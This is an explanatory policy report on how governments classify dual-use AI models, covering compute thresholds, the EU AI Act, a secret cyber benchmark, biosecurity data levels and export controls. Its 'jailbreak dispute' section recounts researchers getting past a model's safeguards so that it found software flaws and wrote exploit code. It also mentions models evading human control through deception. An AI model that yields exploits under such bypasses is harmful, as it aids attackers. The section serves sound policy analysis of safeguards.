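In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, made "dual-use foundation model" a legal category. A model belonged to it if it met five conditions:

1. Its developers trained it on broad data.
2. It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data, such as the next word, without human labels.
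3. It has at least tens of billions of weights.
4. It works across a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of dangerous performance. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. It might also evade human control through deception or obfuscation. The order introduced these examples with "such as", so other dangers could count too. A chatbot with the underlying ability still qualified even if its safeguards made it refuse every request about weapons.

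The fifth condition is close to the biological test of concern, with "easily modified" in place of "no, or only minor, modification". The first four narrow the category. A model with 7 billion weights could not qualify, however good it was at designing pathogens. A larger model trained only on DNA probably could not either, unless DNA from many species counts as "broad data".

### The reporting triggers

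Nobody can apply the fifth condition without testing the model, so the order used a simpler rule to decide who had to report to the government. It told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. They had to describe their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to

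- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations.

These triggers were separate from the definition, so a model could meet the definition but fall below the triggers, or exceed a trigger without having any dangerous ability. Companies had to report but did not need permission to train or release a model.

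The order did not explain why the compute threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of the theoretical speed, reaching the general threshold would take about 29 days.

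### Five models and two lines

The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

or 38 percent of the general line. With the same amount of data, Meta would have needed a model with about 1.07 trillion weights to cross it.

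The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Evo 2 exceeds its compute threshold by a factor of 22, while Llama, which took 17 times as much computing as Evo 2, is below its own threshold. The table adds three other models.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Line | Result |
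|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | Below |
| Evo 2, large | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | Above |
| Evo 2, small | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Too close to call |
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²² | 10²³ | Below |

For the small Evo 2, the rule gives 1.008 × 10²³ operations, but both inputs are rounded, so its developers would have had to count more carefully to know whether it crossed the threshold. Evo 1 is well below the threshold, although researchers used both Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design the bacteriophages.

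The reporting duty might not have applied even to a model as large as Evo 2, because the Arc Institute, which led the work on it, is a nonprofit. The order required "companies" to report on their models, while its rule on computing clusters also covered individuals and other organizations.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers know a model's training compute in advance, unlike its test results, and an auditor can check the figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Compute also correlates fairly well with general ability among models built in similar ways at about the same time. A high threshold exempts most university groups and small companies because they cannot afford that much compute. In these respects, a compute threshold is like the list of agents in the older biological policies.

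The main problem with compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get better performance from less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most of its benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. This was partly because DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion in the formula for training compute would give 6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 18 times too many, so even a figure that is hard to dispute needs rules about what to count.

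A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability each year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. Officials could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover more and more ordinary models.

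Compute is an even worse guide to specialized dangers. The 2022 drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules was far too small to reach either threshold. Fine-tuning adds very little to a model's total compute, even when it gives the model a dangerous ability. A compute threshold can also cover models without such dangers, since the trigger applied to "any model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even one that only forecasts the weather.

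How much these errors matter depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. The weather company would have had to write a report, which is a small burden, but the same threshold would be hard to defend if models above it were banned. The missed models are the more serious problem because nobody has any reason to look at them again.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, handles some of these errors better. A general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3.1 took nearly four times that many, although it was below the American threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is below both thresholds.

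A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. Compute is therefore a first filter, and officials can reclassify models on either side of the threshold. If a model remains classified as posing a systemic risk, its developer must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

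The EU AI Act's rules for models cover only general-purpose ones. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give models for playing chess and modeling the weather as examples of specialized models that these rules don't cover, even if they were trained with a lot of compute. This exempts harmless weather models, but it probably also exempts Evo 2, a biological model. The EU has no equivalent of the American compute threshold for biological models.

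### What outlived the order

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it. No published model seems to have crossed the general compute threshold before the rescission.

After the executive order ended, California adopted a law on frontier AI in September 2025 that uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning by the developer toward the total. The executive order had also commissioned a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, published in 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. It had also told agencies to encourage DNA suppliers to screen customers' orders, an effort the Trump administration has continued in its own form.

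The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had drafted voluntary guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advised developers to anticipate misuse before building a model, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk of misuse, and release the model only after managing that risk. NIST published a second draft five days before the rescission, with new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The comment period closed in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. Developers can still use the draft, but the legal category in its title no longer exists.

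NIST also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register and signed on June 2, abandoned compute as the measure for classifying models. It directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether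 a model has reached the threshold.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

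The order's 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Many accounts describe the period slightly differently, as a review before public release. Earlier drafts had set it at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

This category is much narrower than Biden's. A model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, and neither would a protein-design model, regardless of what it could design. But officials measure one dangerous ability directly, so a small, efficient model can qualify even if it uses little compute.

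The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary system may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Some observers doubt that the system is really voluntary, especially since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days after the order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

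### Secret criteria

The order defined a covered frontier model only by the test, and the threshold is still secret as of December 2026. The White House confirmed in early August that it had finished the framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended briefings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court brief from a nonprofit suing for the records, collects these reports. By these accounts, the framework covers closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either part of that description. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs every use. Semafor's *The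 White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that officials would examine only the top models from US developers.

The reported exclusion of open models is odd for a classification based on danger. Two models with the same test score could be treated differently because one company plans to publish its model's weights, even though nobody can withdraw them after publication. The order's text does not mention the exclusion. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* suggests that the aim is to keep American open models competitive with Chinese ones. The EU makes no such exception for open models with systemic risk.

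Protect Democracy argues that the order provided for classifying only the benchmarking method, not the rest of the framework. An unnamed White House official seemed to agree in August, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But on October 30, the government withheld the seven-page framework partly under the legal exemption for classified information. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list of 30 withheld records, totaling 60 pages. Twenty-eight of the records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The first is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules.

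Some secrecy is defensible. If the government published its test, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which techniques officials feared most. Semafor's columnist also argues that the main purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

But the government could keep its tests secret and still publish the threshold for testing a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, and cites export controls as a precedent. For decades, officials published the encryption strength or computer performance that required a licence while keeping their assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer can read the length of an encryption key from a specification,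 while cyber ability has no such unit. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, followed by the classified tests. This would bring back the weaknesses of compute thresholds, but they would matter less because the screen would be used only to select models for testing.

Secrecy also favors companies that already know the rules. Six large technology companies reportedly attended the August briefing, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A new company could ask the government whether its model is covered, but it would have to plan and raise money without knowing what being covered would involve.

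### Are these dual-use classifications?

| | 14110 definition | 14110 triggers | EU presumption | 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Size, breadth and dangerous ability | Compute | Compute, open to rebuttal | Cyber test |
| When known | After testing | Before training | Before training | After testing |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and others | Not specified | Systemic risks | Cyberattacks |
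| Result | None by itself | Report to government | Duty to assess and reduce risks | Voluntary early access |
| Benefits weighed | No | No | No | No |

The definition in Order 14110 comes closest to that of dual-use research of concern (DURC). It includes tests of magnitude and directness, but is based on the abilities a model has or could easily gain instead of predicted outcomes. The compute triggers have none of these elements. Order 14409 tests for a dangerous ability, but outsiders cannot tell how much danger its threshold represents. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's category to export controls on goods with civilian and military uses, which is the other sense of "dual use".

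The AI categories do not mention benefits (bottom row of the table), but this is a weaker objection than it may seem, because the 2024 definition of DURC did not mention them either. It left them for reviewers to weigh at a later step, which the AI categories lack. Order 14110 asked officials to consider AI's benefits in countering weapons threats, but only in a study. A developer in the EU can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, but not that the model's benefits justify the risk.

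Leaving out the benefits may be acceptable while the consequences are mild. Suppose a chatbot is worth $5 billion a year to its users, so a 30-day delay for review costs them about $410 million. If the review lowers the chance of a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage by at least 0.41 percentage points, its expected benefit covers that cost. Order 14409 does not require anyone to make this calculation, and for a month's delay a rough guess is probably good enough. Leaving out the benefits would be much harder to justify if officials used the same category to block a release.

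Early access for trusted partners at least puts a model's benefits to use, since a model that finds flaws for attackers can find them for defenders first. In 2024, policy researchers proposed a broader system called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the software's maker before telling the public. Developers and outside researchers would report a newly discovered dangerous ability to a government coordinator, who would pass the important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare for it. Experts interviewed by the researchers often complained that existing definitions of dual-use capabilities were too vague. A vague definition could lead cautious companies to report too much and others too little.

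The administration has since built something similar for software flaws. Order 14409 created a clearinghouse, launched in July 2026 as GOLD EAGLE, that works with AI companies to find vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It does not handle reports about what models can do. The 2024 proposal also included biology, where a few weeks' warning is less useful. A company can sometimes repair its software within days, but developing and distributing a new vaccine takes far longer than 30 days.

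## Classifying the training data

Compute thresholds and capability tests classify models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) instead proposes classifying some of the data that biological models learn from. The paper, by researchers in law, health security and AI, sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with access rules that get stricter at each level. A four-page version appeared in *Science* the same month.

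The idea goes back to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on precautions for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed controls on data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, but Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that the researchers supported data controls in general.

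### Why data and not models

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and coding skills are becoming easy to get, while good data on pathogens are scarcer because they still take money and expertise to produce. A government can also set rules for data that do not exist yet.

Developers of biological models currently decide for themselves which data to leave out of training. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the framework's designers, told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some make their best guess.

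Controls on data might also give developers less reason to keep model weights private, because the data needed to fine-tune the models for dangerous tasks would be harder to get.

### The five levels

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells) | People with managed accounts |
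| BDL-2 | Host range, stability, evasion of detection and similar traits, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | People with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in families likely to infect humans | People with an approved use |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in families likely to cause human pandemics | People who pass screening in advance |

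The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0. BDL-1 mostly covers genetic sequences and protein structures. The higher levels mostly cover functional data, which connect a virus's genes or proteins to what it does. A plain sequence from a human virus might be BDL-1, for example, while measurements of how changes to that virus affect immunity could be BDL-3 or BDL-4.

Each level would keep the precautions of the one below and add more. At BDL-1, the data provider would log each use, limit bulk downloads and watch for unusual behavior. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaked data. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system. The data would stay inside, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would stay inside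 too, so the classification of the data would also restrict the model.

Not all of these tools are ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that hidden marks may not survive editing or laboratory work, and masking data throughout a research project may be impossible. Health researchers already use secure environments, including OpenSAFELY in England, but not for large AI training runs.

### How new data would get a level

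The rules would cover only newly created data. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules and revise them regularly. The rules would bind all scientists, whereas the US dual-use policies bind only institutions that take federal money.

Suppose a company plans to study which animals a livestock virus can infect. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would use a simple tool from the Board to classify the project by virus family, the traits under study and the amount of data. The project would probably be classified as BDL-2, because it concerns host range. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the company could appeal to an independent body. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. If Congress did not act quickly, NIH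 could start with its own rules.

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local judgement. They criticize the DURC policies for requiring scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use that phrase. They expect the Board to replace it with specific virus families, data types and quantities. The levels would then be easier for committees to apply but could have gaps, as other lists do.

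### Borrowings from DURC and biosafety

Eight of the nine outcomes in the 2024 DURC policy have a counterpart in the levels, and the exception concerns toxins. Every restricted level is about viruses, so data on the anthrax bacterium would currently be BDL-0, even though the anthrax letters helped prompt the first dual-use rules. This is because the scheme prioritizes pandemics, as Pannu, Bloomfield and others had in their list of dangerous AI capabilities.

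DURC reviewers ask whether an experiment will change an agent or its effects, whereas data can be BDL-3 even if the virus is unmodified. A study of how a natural virus spreads among people might therefore need no DURC review and still produce restricted data. Only BDL-4 requires an enhancement over known natural strains.

The scheme's name, its numbering and the idea of giving legitimate researchers regulated access all come from laboratory biosafety levels. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the two sets of numbers do not correspond. A laboratory's level depends on how dangerous the material is to handle, while a data level depends on what a model could learn from the data. An experiment on a single viral protein might be safe to perform and still yield BDL-4 data.

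### The argument

The case for the levels rests on four premises:

1. Biological models gain dangerous capabilities from particular kinds of data.
2. Those data are a small share of all biological data.
3. Governments can still control new data of these kinds.
4. Controlling them would cost science little.

If all four are true, restricting a narrow band of new data should lower the risk at an acceptable price.

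### What happens when developers leave viruses out

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers excluded viral data and found that the models did poorly on some tasks involving viruses. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company also removed some proteins from organisms on the US select-agent list.

Evo 2's developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance on certain tasks involving the excluded viruses. Testers tried to get it to produce proteins from dangerous viruses, and the team described the results as "effectively random".

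These results are consistent with the premise, but nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its training data had included the viruses. Protein models tend to handle viral proteins poorly anyway. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) found that such models represent viral proteins differently from cellular proteins, whether their developers excluded viral data or included a small amount.

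In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of protein model with and without viral proteins at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At every size, the models trained without viral data were worse at predicting viral sequences and about as good at predicting others. Only the two largest models were clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations when trained without viral data.

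Excluding viral data had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, models trained without viral data improved only 36 percent as much on viral mutations as models trained on all the data, but 99 percent as much on other mutations.

This is good evidence that viral data matter, but two of the researchers had also helped design the data levels. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each version only once and measured predictions, not the ability to cause harm. Most of the loss in performance came from a single family of viruses, which the models with full data handled best.

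The study also tests the levels only partly, because it excluded sequences, which are mostly BDL-1. Bloomfield and colleagues reserve their strictest controls for functional data because they assume that sequence alone is not enough to predict how a virus behaves in a living host. They concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If future models can also learn traits such as transmissibility from sequences alone, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the scheme.

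AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes data exclusion as effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

### How small the dangerous share is

Maiwald and colleagues also compared narrow and broad exclusions. Removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11 percent of the training entries, while removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8 percent. For a model with 650 million weights, the narrow exclusion produced

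0.102 ÷ 0.161 ≈ 63 percent

of the broad one's loss on viral sequences. A small part of the data can therefore have a large effect on what a model learns about viruses.

That result also casts some doubt on a safety argument made for *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses. Its developers judged its risk to be low partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. The two models work differently, but the rarity of these viruses in the data does not alone show that they have little influence on the model.

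The National Academies had already raised the main objection to the second premise, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). They argue that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove to block risky predictions while preserving useful ones. A model that predicts whether a virus will become more virulent may draw on the same data as one that checks whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research.

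When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some viral families from the training data, the model's performance fell mostly on those families, so a developer or government can exclude only the families of concern. But this removes useful knowledge about a virus along with the harmful knowledge. Bloomfield and colleagues propose letting approved scientists still use the data, which would preserve the benefits only if the access system works well.

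### Retraining on other data

Bloomfield and colleagues would not restrict existing data, so their scheme would not stop a determined group from training a model on viral data that are already public. It might only delay a group that produces its own data. They respond that pathogen data are expensive to produce, and that scientists have not yet collected the most worrying functional data.

The effect of the controls depends on how fast the data grow. If the stock of functional data doubled every two years, the new rules would cover half of it after two years and three quarters after four. The old data would still be available, but models that relied on them would fall further behind. The argument is weaker for plain sequences, because so many are already public.

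Foreign data are another problem. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast episode with Pannu and Bloomfield, argues that the US should lead because most data in the higher levels come from American laboratories. But research could move abroad, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what models might learn from datasets held by companies or states. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

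### The cost to vaccines and other research

BDL-3 and BDL-4 cover data on how viruses spread and escape immunity, which vaccine designers need. Pannu, one of the scheme's designers, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post such data where people can download them anonymously.

Medical privacy has been cited as a precedent for restricting access to training data. Scientists already accept limits on access to patients' genetic data, and the NIH's All of Us program lets approved researchers analyze such data inside a secure system. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed agreements to take part.

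The precedent is less encouraging for AI. According to the National Academies, All of Us does not let researchers export the models they build in its system or use its data to train outside foundation models. Committees for an older NIH database review each request separately, which Bloomfield and colleagues note can take months. They therefore want guaranteed deadlines and appeals. Secure systems with enough computing power for AI would also be expensive, so they ask Congress to fund a shared one for small laboratories. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes their *Science* paper as saying that the rules should not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries.

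Delay would matter most during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post otherwise favorable to the scheme, argues that officials probably could not do this fast enough. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers used early data on the virus to choose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4, and a panel would have had to waive the rules before anyone knew how serious the disease was.

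An automatic exception could solve this. The restrictions might lapse when a health agency first reports a new virus spreading among people, and a panel would later decide whether to restore them. But nobody could recall data released in the meantime.

### Support and adoption in 2026

Several policy groups supported similar ideas in 2026. In May, Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) proposed managed access to American biological data, including pathogen data, partly to make scattered datasets easier to use. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study published in August, wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the data most open to misuse. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues' *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report also published in August, includes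 recommendations on governing biological data.

No funder, database or government appears to have adopted the levels by early December 2026. The closest official step was an NIH (2025) proposal for uniform rules on controlled-access data, but it covers research data about human participants, not pathogens. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. This is compatible with restricting pathogen data if the government keeps the most sensitive data in secure systems. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* suggests that national laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos could host these systems, since they already combine powerful computers with secure facilities and experimental biology.

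## Treating a model as an export-controlled item

Export control restricts who can receive a finished model, unlike data levels, which would restrict what developers can put into it. The United States has applied export control to AI models twice, in a general rule of January 2025 that officials never enforced and in a June 2026 order to one company, Anthropic. China proposed its own controls in October 2026.

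### Lists and letters

The Commerce Department's main tool is the Commerce Control List, which describes items by technical features that an exporter can check. For example, the entry for advanced chips, as given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covers a chip with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its performance density is 5.92 or more. A chip with a total processing performance of 2,000 falls under this entry if its performance density is 6, but under a neighboring entry that applies to fewer countries if its density is 5.

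Changing the list usually takes a public rulemaking. In urgent cases, the department can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Unlike a list entry, which covers every product that meets its parameters, a letter binds only the company that receives it, even if a competitor sells something similar.

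An export can also take place inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in San Francisco, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule does not apply to U.S. permanent residents.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The January 2025 rule added an entry for the weights of closed models, those with unpublished weights, if their training took at least 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110 had used the same threshold to decide who had to report to the government. Companies would need a licence to send the weights abroad, and officials would refuse one by default for most countries. Companies based in the United States or 18 other places, mostly close allies, could use an exception if they met security requirements. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on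 chips made with US technology.

The bureau chose to control weights because a terrorist group that obtained them could keep the model's abilities permanently. It called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

The bureau exempted published weights. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and judged that for now the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Its examples of the benefits were independent safety research and translation apps built by small companies. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, since anyone who wanted to misuse AI could download the open one instead.

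This second exemption would have let the threshold rise. Suppose training a model as capable as the best open one took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Closed models below that figure would not need a licence. A developer could also take a published model and privately train it further with up to a quarter as much compute, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, without coming under the rule. The threshold would have kept up with progress better than the fixed one in Order 14110, but a single company could have raised it for everyone by publishing a very powerful model.

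The bureau placed no new restrictions on using models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), so a customer in a country that could not receive the weights could still query the model.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) not to apply it, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. But the bureau did not formally repeal the rule, and a year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that it was still legally in effect and that the department had taken none of the steps needed to replace it.

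### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

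Lutnick partly lifted the controls on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that allowed approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained under export control. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, which makes sense for an export control because officials knew who would be using it.

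On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

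The episode also affected other developers. OpenAI received no public order, but at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not given the June letter the formal review that a licence application would get. He said the law did not require such a review.

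### The jailbreak dispute

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that the government imposed controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

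Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which were minor and already known. It warned that developers could hardly release anything new if the government withdrew every model with a weakness like this. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to establish a fair and transparent process.

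Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, several models weaker than Fable 5 found the same flaws, and all eight models the company tested could write the same exploit code. These results are good evidence that the Amazon researchers had not obtained anything new from Fable 5. They do not fully resolve the government's concern, because a broader jailbreak might have given the public the abilities of Mythos 5. No tester had found one, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

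Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, the department's abrupt action is harder to explain.

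The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the user gets beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack the technique works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

The first and third resemble the baseline and directness tests that a reviewer might apply to a model under the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first. None of the four accounts for the benefits of keeping a model available.

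### Is a reply to a prompt an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

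These provisions do not obviously support an order covering every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 law and whether other companies' models had the same hacking abilities.

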